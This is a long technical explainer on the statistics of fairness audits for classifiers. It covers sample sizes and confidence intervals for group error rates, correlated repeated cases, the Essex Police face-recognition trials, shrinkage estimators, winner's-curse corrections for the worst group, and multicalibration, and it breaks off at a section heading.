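An auditor needs about 435 independent cases from each group to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. Many groups in published evaluations are far smaller, and ten photographs of one person provide less information than one photograph each of ten people. A small test that finds no significant difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that their error rates are equal.

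### The uncertainty of one group's error rate

An auditor who tests $n$ cases from a group gets a slightly different error rate with each new sample. If the true rate is $p$, the typical size of this variation is the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a classifier makes three errors in 50 cases. The measured error rate is 6%, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The simplest 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range of −0.6% to 12.6%. A negative error rate is impossible, and the method is unreliable in small samples because it estimates the standard error from the same few errors.

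The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. With $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For three errors in 50 cases, the measured error rate is 6% and the interval runs from about 2% to 16%. For 30 errors in 500 cases, the rate is the same but the interval runs from 4.2% to 8.4%. With ten times as many cases, the interval is still about a third as wide, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$.

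When a classifier makes no errors at all, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. The chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A classifier that makes no errors on 50 cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%. In the 2018 audit, Microsoft's gender classifier made no errors on about 27 lighter-skinned South African women, but its true error rate for such women could have been as high as 11%.

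### Cases needed to find a gap

A comparison of two groups takes more cases because both error rates are uncertain. The power of a test is the chance that it finds a significant difference when a real gap of a given size exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. If the true error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mean is $\bar p$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

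cases for a test at the usual 5% level.

| True error rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | About 75 |
| 5% and 10% | About 435 |
| 5% and 7% | About 2,200 |

With only 50 cases in each group, a test has 80% power only for a gap in error rates of about 20 points, such as 5% against 25%. A larger comparison group helps only up to a point. Even if an auditor knew that everyone else's error rate was exactly 5%, they would need about 185 cases from a group with a 10% error rate to show reliably that its rate is higher.

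A false negative rate counts only people who have the condition, so if 5% of a group has it, finding 435 such people means testing 8,700.

### When one person supplies many cases

These formulas assume that the results are independent. Repeated images of one person break this assumption, because whatever caused an error on one image is often present in the others. If a woman looks very much like a stranger in a police database, several of her photographs may produce the same false match.

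If each person supplies $m$ cases and the results for one person have correlation $\rho$, the squared standard error grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0, every photograph counts in full. With a correlation of 1, extra photographs of the same person add nothing.

The test of the UK police database shows how large the effect can be. The National Physical Laboratory measured a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, with a standard error of 2.6 points, from 60 volunteers. It ran about ten searches per volunteer to measure this rate, so Black women probably accounted for nearly 600. If those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been only about 1.2 points. The actual standard error implies that they gave about as much information as 130 independent searches, and the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 15%.

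More photographs of the same 60 women would barely have reduced the standard error. At the correlation these figures imply, about 0.4, even an unlimited number would have reduced it only to about 2.4 points. Recruiting twice as many women would have reduced it to about 1.8.

Treating repeated examples from the same person as independent can also produce findings that the data do not support. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* analysed five commercial speech recognition programs on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When the analysis treated every recording as independent, the results suggested that the combination of race and gender affected errors beyond the separate effects of each. With one average per speaker, the separate effects remained but the evidence for an extra effect of the combination disappeared.

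### Two tests of the Essex police cameras

Essex Police uses live face recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. The force commissioned two tests of its software, which is made by Corsight, and the results seemed to conflict.

In the first test, by the University of Cambridge, 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the program was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist than other participants. It also misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The Cambridge researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

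Six people is a very small sample for that conclusion. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Three or more would be Black 17% of the time, so the result depends on a single person. The Wilson interval for the Black share of misidentified people runs from 30% to 90%. The trial could therefore detect an extreme imbalance in false matches but not measure its size.

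The second test, described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), used street footage from 2022 in which the 401 volunteers from the database test each walked past cameras about ten times. At the threshold Essex Police uses, 55 on Corsight's scale, the laboratory found no significant difference between demographic groups in either true matches or false alerts.

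But even with a watchlist of 180,000 images, there were only seven false alerts, from three people. The percentages imply that one Black woman caused five of them. One of the 60 Black women had a false alert, compared with none of the 168 white volunteers. The 95% interval for the share of Black women affected is 0.3% to 9%, and the upper limit for white people is about 2% by the rule of three. The risk could therefore be the same for both groups, or several times higher for Black women.

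At lower thresholds, where false alerts were more common, the test did find a gap. At a threshold of 50, the false alert rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for white people, and the variation between groups was significant. At 40, the rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. These gaps make it more likely that one also exists at 55 but is too small for a test of this size to detect.

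The laboratory expects false alerts to fall in proportion as the watchlist shrinks. With a watchlist of 18,000 images and a threshold of 55, the false alert rate for Black women would be about 1 in 1,200, just within the police guideline of 1 in 1,000. But the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the test does not show that the program meets the guideline for this group.

The test of true matches was more informative. The program recognised 90.8% of Black volunteers' appearances and 87.6% of white volunteers', a gap of 3.2 points with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. A test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 6 points here, so this one could easily have missed a gap of 4 points. Differences between filming days complicate the comparison further, because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest recognition rate.

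So the two tests do not contradict each other. Both measured a higher recognition rate for Black people, but the difference was significant only in the Cambridge trial. The tests also took place in different conditions, and a gap can be larger in harder ones. The program recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist in Chelmsford, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test.

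Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge trial. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the force's data ethics committee advised it not to ignore either result and suggested that the two research teams discuss the difference together. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) concluded that a threshold of 55 was fair, with "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". It also stated that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the four out of six in the Cambridge trial.

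Records from real deployments cannot settle the question either. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, counts four false alerts among nearly 2.6 million faces, which is too few to compare groups. After the cameras returned, Biometric Update reported no false matches in about 353,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the overall rate could be as high as 1 in 118,000, and the rate for a small group could be higher. These records also don't include missed matches, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unrecognised.

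### No significant difference does not mean equality

An auditor who finds no significant difference should report the confidence interval for the gap and the smallest gap that the test had a good chance of finding. To offer evidence of equality, the auditor also has to decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit for true matches in the Corsight test had been 5 points, the interval of −1 to 7 would have failed this standard even though the difference was not significant.

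In heart ultrasound, the data often don't settle the question. Feeney and colleagues tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, on 599 labelled scans. They calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same cases and measures how much the result varies.

One model sorted scans into three levels of severity. Its balanced accuracy, here the average accuracy over the three levels, was 80.5% for women and 69.8% for men. The gap of nearly 11 points was not statistically significant. The interval ran from 62% to 94% for women and from 50% to 84% for men. The model did better on women in two of the three test sets and better on men in the other. For Asian and Latino patients the intervals ran from 33% to 100%, and guessing would score 33%.

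The same caution applies to larger datasets. The diabetes example in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* uses evaluation sets of 5,000 hospital admissions, but dividing them by race, age and sex leaves almost half of the 32 groups with fewer than 25 cases. The analysis detected no variation in false negative rates. The paper concludes that the samples were too small and rejects the interpretation that performance was equal.

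### Borrowing strength from other groups

An auditor who can't collect more data can use results from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest method is shrinkage, which pulls each group's measured error rate towards the common mean. One version, called empirical Bayes, estimates the rate for group $g$ as

$$\hat e_g = \bar e + w_g\,(Z_g - \bar e), \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}$$

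where $Z_g$ is the measured rate, $\bar e$ is the common mean, $\tau$ is how much the true rates vary between groups, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result. The method estimates $\bar e$ and $\tau$ from the data.

Suppose the common mean is 5% and the true rates typically differ from it by 3 points. In a group of 20 cases with four errors, the measured rate is 20%, but it gets a weight of 27%, so the estimate is 9%. In a group of 500 cases with 100 errors, the same measured rate gets a weight of 90%, so the estimate is about 19%. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, provided that the groups' true rates cluster around a common mean, but the estimate for any particular group may be less accurate.

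Structured regression also uses what groups have in common. An estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on results for other women, other older people and other Hispanic people. The method models each group's rate as a baseline $\theta_0$ plus contributions from its features $\phi_g$, which include its attributes and a separate term for the group itself. It chooses the contributions $\theta_j$ that minimise

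$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{\sigma^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi_g - Z_g\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the same result as measuring each group separately, while a very large $\lambda$ gives every group the same estimate. Cross-validation, which checks predictions on held-out data, selects a value in between. The method works best when a few attributes explain most of the variation.

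To measure the gain, the structured regression study treated results from nearly 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Both shrinkage and structured regression were substantially more accurate than separate estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still covered the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing the intervals that much with separate estimates would take about 56% more cases. This gain is useful, but estimates for a group of 20 would still be much less precise than for a group of 435.

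Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, address a situation in which several customers, such as hospitals, use the same model and each tests it on its own data. For groups defined by sex and age, SureMap assumes that the true rate is

$$\mu_g = \theta_g + \tau_0\zeta + \tau_{\text{sex}}\zeta^{\text{sex}} + \tau_{\text{age}}\zeta^{\text{age}} + \tau_{\text{both}}\zeta_g$$

where $\theta_g$ is a starting estimate that can come from other customers' results. Each $\zeta$ is a random effect, shared by everyone, by people of the same sex, by people of the same age or by nobody outside the group. The $\tau$ values set how large these effects tend to be. SureMap chooses them with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error of the results without knowing the true rates. Customers need to share only group averages, counts and an estimate of the variance,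 so patients' records can stay in the hospital.

With data from a single customer, SureMap matched strong existing methods and was significantly more accurate in some tests with intersectional groups. With data from several customers, it improved the estimates in every setting that Khodak and colleagues tried, and adding even one customer helped. SureMap assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve and that a single result has the same variance in every group. Both assumptions are doubtful for a group with ten cases and no errors.

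Borrowing from other groups can hide a group that truly differs. If the true error rate in the group of 20 is 20%, shrinkage lowers a correct measurement to 9%, and the group would meet a 10% limit. The danger is greatest when one small group fails and all the others are alike, because $\tau$ is then small and shrinkage towards the mean is strong. Structured regression has a similar weakness when only a combination of attributes causes the failure. In the invented example of women on scanner B, the error rate was not raised for women overall or for scanner B overall, so only the separate term for that group could reveal the problem. With few cases, the penalty may shrink this term to zero.

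An auditor should therefore publish the measured rate and its interval beside the borrowed estimate. A large difference between the measured rate and the borrowed estimate is a reason to collect more cases from that group.

### Software and targeted collection

The meval toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen automates much of this work for medical imaging. It needs only the model's predictions, the true labels and the recorded attributes. It calculates Wilson intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and for AUROC it switches to a small-sample method in groups of 50 or fewer.

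To test a gap, meval shuffles the cases between groups many times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large. It then corrects for multiple tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It compares each group with people who differ on every attribute that defines the group. Young women are compared with older men, so the test leaves out older women and young men. An auditor who wants to compare young women with everyone else needs a different test.

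Software can't create information that the sample lacks. For their chest X-ray example, Sutariya and Petersen kept one image per patient and tried to include 35 positive cases of each label from each of five racial groups. This gave small groups a far larger share of the sample than random sampling would have. Even so, if a model finds 28 of a group's 35 positive cases, the interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from 64% to 90%.

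Random sampling is an inefficient way to fill a small group. Black patients make up about 4% of the ultrasound collection that Feeney and colleagues studied, so finding 435 of them would mean scanning about 10,500 patients. Feeney and colleagues recommend recruiting people from underrepresented groups directly. An auditor who does this has to weight the groups by their real shares of patients before calculating aggregate accuracy.

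## Why does the worst group look worse than it is?

The group with the worst measured performance tends to look worse than it is, because sampling error helps determine which group ranks last. This selection bias arises even when each group's own estimate is unbiased. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of 20 groups, and an auditor tests 100 independent cases from each. On average, the worst group will have a measured error rate of about 15.6%.

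That figure comes from a bell-curve approximation. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. An exact calculation with whole numbers of errors gives 15.9%.

An ordinary confidence interval for the worst group often misses the true error rate. If the worst group has 16 errors, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 10.1% to 24.4%, which is just above the true rate. The worst group in this example has 16 or more errors in 56% of audits, so the interval contains the true rate in only 44% of them.

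### How large the bias is

Let $e_g$ be the true error rate of group $g$, $\hat e_g$ its measured rate and $w$ the group that is truly worst. The highest measured rate can never be lower than the measured rate of $w$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_g \hat e_g\right] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat e_w] = e_w = \max_g e_g$$

The two sides are equal only if $w$ always has the highest measured rate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies the same inequality to experiments in which a company tries several options and adopts the one that did best. Economists call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

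The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as each group gets larger. The table shows the average measured error of the worst group when every group's true error is 10%. Its values come from a bell-curve approximation, which makes them slightly too low for small groups.

| Number of groups | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 1,600 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
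| 20 | 15.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 13.8% | 11.9% |

When groups differ in size, the smallest usually look worst. With ten groups of 25 cases and ten of 400, the highest measured error rate averages about 19% among the small groups and 12% among the large ones.

Real differences between groups reduce the bias. If the true rates in the 20 groups follow a bell curve around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst measured rate averages 17.9% and that group's true rate averages 14.0%, so the bias is about 4 points instead of 5.6. If one group is far worse than all the others, it has the worst measured rate in almost every sample and the bias nearly disappears.

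### Measured gaps are too large as well

Chance also makes the best group look better than it is. In the example with 20 identical groups, the lowest measured error averages 4.8%, so the auditor would typically report a gap of 11 points where none exists.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of the differences between groups, including the gap, the ratio and the variance, and found that all of them are too high on average. Its simulations divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compares 15 age bands and 40 languages could therefore conclude that a classifier varies more by language than by age, even if the true variation is the same.

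The variance is the easiest summary to correct. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$ and there are $K$ groups, then

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. In the example, that term is 9 squared percentage points, which is all of the expected variance.

Bootstrap intervals need a further correction, because resampling the data adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with an average of 50 people each. Uncorrected 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance at most 15% of the time. Subtracting one layer of noise gave coverage of 0% to 68%, depending on the scenario, and subtracting both gave coverage of at least 93%.

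The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals suggested that its sensitivity differed by age and by race, but the corrected intervals were consistent with equal sensitivity across groups.

### Testing the selected group again

The simplest remedy is to test the selected group on new cases. Bad luck in the first sample may have helped get the group selected, but the new cases played no part in the selection, so their error rate is unbiased. In the example, the auditor needs 100 new cases from one group, not 2,000 from all 20. A typical result would be 10 errors, with an interval of 5.5% to 17.4% for the error rate. The new cases must come from the same population as the old ones, and the auditor must not pool the two samples, because pooling samples of equal size would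 bring back half of the bias.

An auditor who can't collect new cases can split the existing ones, choosing the worst group on one half and measuring it on the other. This widens the interval and makes the choice of group less reliable. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, estimated the second effect in simulations based on a US trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing the best site with half the data instead of all of it reduced the average benefit at the chosen site by more than 25%.

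Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. But the selected group may differ between the halves, and then the average doesn't describe either group.

### Intervals that hold for every group at once

Another approach is to make the intervals wide enough that they probably all contain their groups' true rates. When they all do, so does the interval for whichever group came out worst.

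The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the groups. For 95% confidence across 20 groups, each interval may have only a 0.25% chance of missing the true rate, so the multiplier in the Wilson formula rises from 1.96 to 3.02. For the group with 16 errors, the interval widens by about half, running from 7.9% to 29.8%, and now includes the true rate. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of groups, and would be only about 4.7 even for the 15,624 possible groups in the earlier six-attribute example. The correction remains valid however much the groups overlap, but the intervals are then wider than necessary because the estimates for overlapping groups tend to be wrong together.

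Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take account of the overlap. For each bootstrap sample, their software recalculates how far each group's error lies from a target, such as the overall error. It scales the change in each group's result to allow for the group's size and records the largest change. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest changes, $t^*$, sets the allowance for every group:

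$$\text{lower bound for } g = \hat\epsilon_g - t^*\,\frac{\hat s_g}{\hat p_g^{\,2}}$$

where $\hat\epsilon_g$ is the measured difference from the target, $\hat p_g$ is the group's share of the sample and $\hat s_g$ is the scaling factor. If the lower bound is above zero, the group really is worse than the target, at the chosen level of confidence. A matching upper bound can certify that a group is not much worse.

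The auditor chooses a minimum share, such as 1% of cases, below which the bounds become much looser. With the recommended settings, halving a group's share increases the allowance by about 40% for groups above this minimum and quadruples it for groups below. The method assumes independent cases and a large sample. In one simulation, bounds that should have held in 90% of samples held in 84% with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600.

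Cherian and Candès consider a weaker guarantee sufficient when the aim is only to flag groups for further study. Their method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They divided 6,781 defendants into dozens of groups by race, sex and age and applied the method to their reoffending scores. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, it flagged nearly every group of people under 25 as having a false positive rate at least 5 points above average.

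### Correcting for the selection itself

Andrews and colleagues model the selection directly. The worst group's measured rate must exceed the runner-up's, or the auditor would have selected a different group. If the measured rate is $x$, the runner-up's is $r$, the standard error is $s$ and the true rate is $\mu$, the chance of a result at least as high as $x$, given that it exceeds $r$, is

$$\frac{1-\Phi\left(\dfrac{x-\mu}{s}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(\dfrac{r-\mu}{s}\right)}$$

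where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The corrected estimate is the value of $\mu$ that makes this chance 50%, and the ends of the 95% interval are the values that make it 2.5% and 97.5%.

The correction for selection depends heavily on the error rate of the second-worst group. Suppose the worst group has 16% error with a standard error of 3 points. If the second-worst group has 14% error, the corrected estimate is 13.9%, but the interval runs from below zero to 21.6%. If it has 10%, the estimate is 15.9% and the interval is 8.9% to 21.9%, because selection inflates the worst group's error less when the gap between the two groups is larger.

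Such wide intervals are unavoidable. In *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, Hoff and Tokdar (2025) proved that for normally distributed results, any method with exact coverage for each selected group has intervals of infinite average width. They give the example of a study that identifies an underperforming school. The county superintendent may accept intervals that are right 95% of the time across all the schools the study might name, but a school's staff care how often the interval is right when the study names their school. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) points out that intervals valid for all groups at once do not guarantee the coverage the staff want.

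Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method unless someone needs that guarantee. It first calculates a very cautious interval that allows for all groups, then corrects for selection on the assumption that the true value lies inside it. This prevents extreme widths. When they estimated how much children's adult incomes would benefit from growing up in the most promising neighbourhoods of 50 US areas, the average results were:

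| Method | Estimated gain in income rank | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Hybrid | 10.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Fully conditional | 8.2 points | 21.5 points |

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, instead refine the Bonferroni approach so that it corrects mainly for groups that had a realistic chance of coming out worst. If one group is far worse than the rest, their interval is almost as narrow as an uncorrected one. With 20 similar groups, as in the example, the interval is the same as Bonferroni's.

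### Shrinkage as a correction

Shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate towards the common mean, also counteracts selection. In the version of the example where the groups really differ, the true rates and the sampling errors both have a standard deviation of 3 points, so shrinkage halves each group's distance from the mean. The worst measured rate of 17.9% becomes 14.0%, which is, on average, that group's true rate.

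Shrinkage works only if the assumed distribution of true rates is about right. Andrews and colleagues tested it in simulations based on the neighbourhood data, assuming that the true rates followed a bell curve. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. The bell-curve assumption is also wrong in the case described earlier, where one group fails and the rest are alike.

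No single correction is best in every case. In simulations with two options, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equally good, but the uncorrected estimate was best when they differed greatly.

### Groups found by search

A search can test thousands of groups, and each one is another chance to find a high error rate by luck. If it tests 10,000 independent groups of 100 cases, all with a true error rate of 10%, the worst will have a measured error rate of about 23%. Real candidate groups overlap, which reduces the effective number of groups, but the auditor still has to correct for every group the search considered, not just the few it returned.

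Testing the groups on data kept out of the search avoids this problem. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, offer an alternative for clinical trials that search for patients whom a treatment harms or helps unusually. They randomly reweight the patients, recalculate the result for every candidate group and select a winner again. Over many repetitions, the winner's recalculated result tends to exceed its original one, and they use this excess to estimate the bias and subtract it. The list of candidates must stay fixed, and the search must rank groups by the same quantity that the researchers report, a condition that an audit would break if it ranked groups by one score and reported another.

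*Measurement Under Selection* tests a procedure named JANUS that uses decoys to check a search's findings. JANUS starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the error rates of cases with and without each property. To make a decoy, it shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the cases. The cases now labeled yes form a group the same size as the real one but with no systematic connection to the errors, so any difference in its error rate is due to chance.

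Suppose the auditor has $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys. If $R(\tau)$ real properties and $D(\tau)$ decoys show a difference of at least $\tau$, the estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold $\tau$ at which this share is 10% or less. It then checks the remaining properties on held-out cases, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

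The audit examined answers from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. On 160 questions that included a deliberately harder type, JANUS confirmed six of ten candidate patterns, five of which involved the harder type. It confirmed none on two public question sets.

A simpler version of the test on one of those public sets, LongBench v2, shows how apparent patterns disappear. The audit tested 34 candidate properties on 115 questions. In the half of the questions used for the search, 20 properties showed a difference in error rate of at least 10 points. Only one exceeded the threshold of 32 points, which 95% of the decoys stayed below. Questions with that property, many names and similar phrases, had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. On the held-out half, the difference was 5 points, so none of the 20 patterns survived. In the same data, SliceLine, the search program described earlier,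 had found a group with 93% error, compared with 51% overall.

These results don't show that the model's errors were random. In simulations of an audit the size of the LongBench one, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points only 4% of the time, and it reached an 80% success rate only when the difference was about 46 points. The decoys had no clear advantage over standard tests. A conventional correction for multiple testing led to the same findings on all three sets of questions and produced fewer false reports in simulations without real patterns.

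### Errors in the other direction

An auditor who corrects the worst group's score may still have picked the wrong group. In the version of the example with real differences, the selected group's true error averages 14.0%, while the truly worst group's averages 15.6%. If one group has a true error of 15% and the other 19 have 10%, the 15% group alone has the highest measured error in only 36% of audits with 100 cases per group, and it ties for the highest in another 10%.

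Zrnic and Fithian show how to list every group that could plausibly be the worst. The list includes all groups whose measured rate is within twice the lower margin of error of the highest rate. In the example with identical groups, twice the margin is about 18 points. If the highest measured rate is 16%, all 20 groups are on the list, so the audit has not identified a worst group.

Auditors often drop small groups to avoid false alarms, but this can remove the truly worst group, and statistical corrections can't account for a group that was never measured. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalise people whom the data already represent poorly. In the census data, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained only one person. An auditor can't estimate an error rate from one person, but can still list the group as unmeasured.

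Choosing a model by its worst-group score biases that score upward. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 70% on one group and much higher accuracy on every other group. If the validation set has 100 cases from the weak group and the versions make errors independently of each other, the best version will have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 80%. In practice, versions of the same model make many of the same errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller. The developer still needs to measure the chosen version on a test set that wasn't used to choose it.

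### What a report of a worst group should state

A report should give the worst group's number of errors and number of independent cases, an interval that accounts for the group having been picked as the worst, and the method used to compute that interval. It should also state how many groups the auditor examined, including any rejected during a search, and whether the auditor chose them before seeing the results. Readers also need to know which groups were too small to measure, which others could plausibly be the worst, and whether the developer used the same data to choose the model or its threshold.

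For the example, the report could read: "Of 20 groups chosen in advance, group 7 had the highest measured error, with 16 errors in 100 cases. Allowing for all 20 comparisons, its true error rate is between 8% and 30%. Any of the 20 groups could be the worst, and we have not yet tested group 7 on new cases."

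## Can one guarantee cover many overlapping groups?

One guarantee can partly cover many overlapping groups. An algorithm can adjust a classifier's predicted risks until they are right on average in every group of a very large family, including overlapping groups that nobody has listed individually. But the guarantee covers predicted risks, not accuracy, and it is weak for very small groups.

A classifier can meet a guarantee for each attribute separately and still be unfair to combinations of attributes, like the one that gave positive results only to black men and white women. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering". Checking pairs of attributes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose patients split evenly and independently by sex, age and scanner, and a classifier answers yes to anyone with an odd number of the properties "female", "over 60" and "scanned on scanner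 B". Exactly half of any group defined by one or two of these attributes gets a yes, but in a group defined by all three, either everyone does or no one does.

Kearns and colleagues responded by requiring rates, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across a large family of groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently required predicted risks to be correct in each group, whether or not the groups' error rates are equal, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017).

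### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted risk for case $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not. The residual is $y - f(x)$. A predictor is multiaccurate for a family of groups $\mathcal G$ if its residuals average out to almost zero in every group:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y - f(x)\;\big|\;x \in g\,\big]\Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal G$$

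It is multicalibrated if this also holds among the members of each group who receive the same score $v$:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y - f(x)\;\big|\;x \in g,\ f(x) = v\,\big]\Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal G \text{ and every } v$$

Some scores go to very few people, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues let the second condition fail for up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group.

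In an invented example, a hospital scans 400 patients on a fixed or a portable scanner, and a program predicts their risk of a disease. The family contains three groups: everyone, women, and patients scanned on the portable scanner.

| Patients | Number | Predicted risk | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, fixed scanner | 100 | 20% | 30 |
| Women, fixed scanner | 100 | 20% | 10 |
| Men, portable scanner | 100 | 60% | 50 |
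| Women, portable scanner | 100 | 60% | 70 |

The program is multiaccurate. It predicts an average risk of 40% for women, and 80 of the 200 women are ill. Its average predictions are also right for everyone (40%) and for the portable scanner (60%). But it is not multicalibrated, because women with a score of 20% have a true risk of 10%, and women with a score of 60% have a true risk of 70%. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 65%, they would treat none of the 100 women whose true risk is 70%.

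### Running the correction by hand

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct such a predictor by searching for a group and a score at which the mean residual is too far from zero. If the mean residual there is $d$, they add $d$ to those predictions and search again. In the example, the process takes four steps:

| Step | Group and score | Patients affected | Mean residual | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
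| 1 | Women at 20% | Women, fixed scanner | −10 points | 10% |
| 2 | Women at 60% | Women, portable scanner | +10 points | 70% |
| 3 | Everyone at 20% | Men, fixed scanner | +10 points | 30% |
| 4 | Portable scanner at 60% | Men, portable scanner | −10 points | 50% |

The program started out calibrated for everyone together. Correcting the women's scores broke this because it left only men with scores of 20% and 60%. Steps 3 and 4 restored the calibration. In larger problems, one correction can also make another necessary, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends.

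It must end because each step lowers the mean squared error, the average of $(y - f(x))^2$. Take a set of cases that makes up a share $m$ of the population and has mean residual $d$. Write $r$ for the residual before the correction, so that $r - d$ is the residual after it. Within the set, the mean squared error falls by

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[(r-d)^2] = 2d\,\mathbb{E}[r] - d^2 = d^2$$

because $\mathbb{E}[r] = d$. Over the whole population it therefore falls by $m d^2$. Each step in the example moves a quarter of the patients by 10 points and lowers the error by $0.25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$, so the four steps lower it from 0.20 to 0.19. If a correction would push a prediction below 0 or above 1, the algorithm stops it at the limit, which can only reduce the error further.

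A predictor that gives everyone a risk of 50% has a mean squared error of exactly 0.25, and no predictor can go below zero. Suppose every group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, and the algorithm corrects only residuals larger than $\alpha$. For multiaccuracy, each step then lowers the error by more than $\gamma\alpha^2$, so the number of steps is less than

$$\frac{1}{4\gamma\alpha^2}$$

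For multicalibration, the algorithm divides the scores into ranges of width $\lambda$ and ignores any range that holds less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group. There are only $1/\lambda$ ranges, so it ignores at most a share $\alpha$ of each group in total. The smallest set it corrects has a share of $\alpha\lambda\gamma$, which gives a limit of

$$\frac{1}{4\gamma\lambda\alpha^3}$$

With $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ all equal to 0.1, the limits are 250 corrections for multiaccuracy and 25,000 for multicalibration. Estimating $d$ from a sample changes only the constants. The number of groups doesn't appear in either formula, so the worst-case limit is the same for a million groups as for ten. The finished predictor is a list of corrections, which a hospital applies in sequence for each new patient.

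### Finding the group to correct

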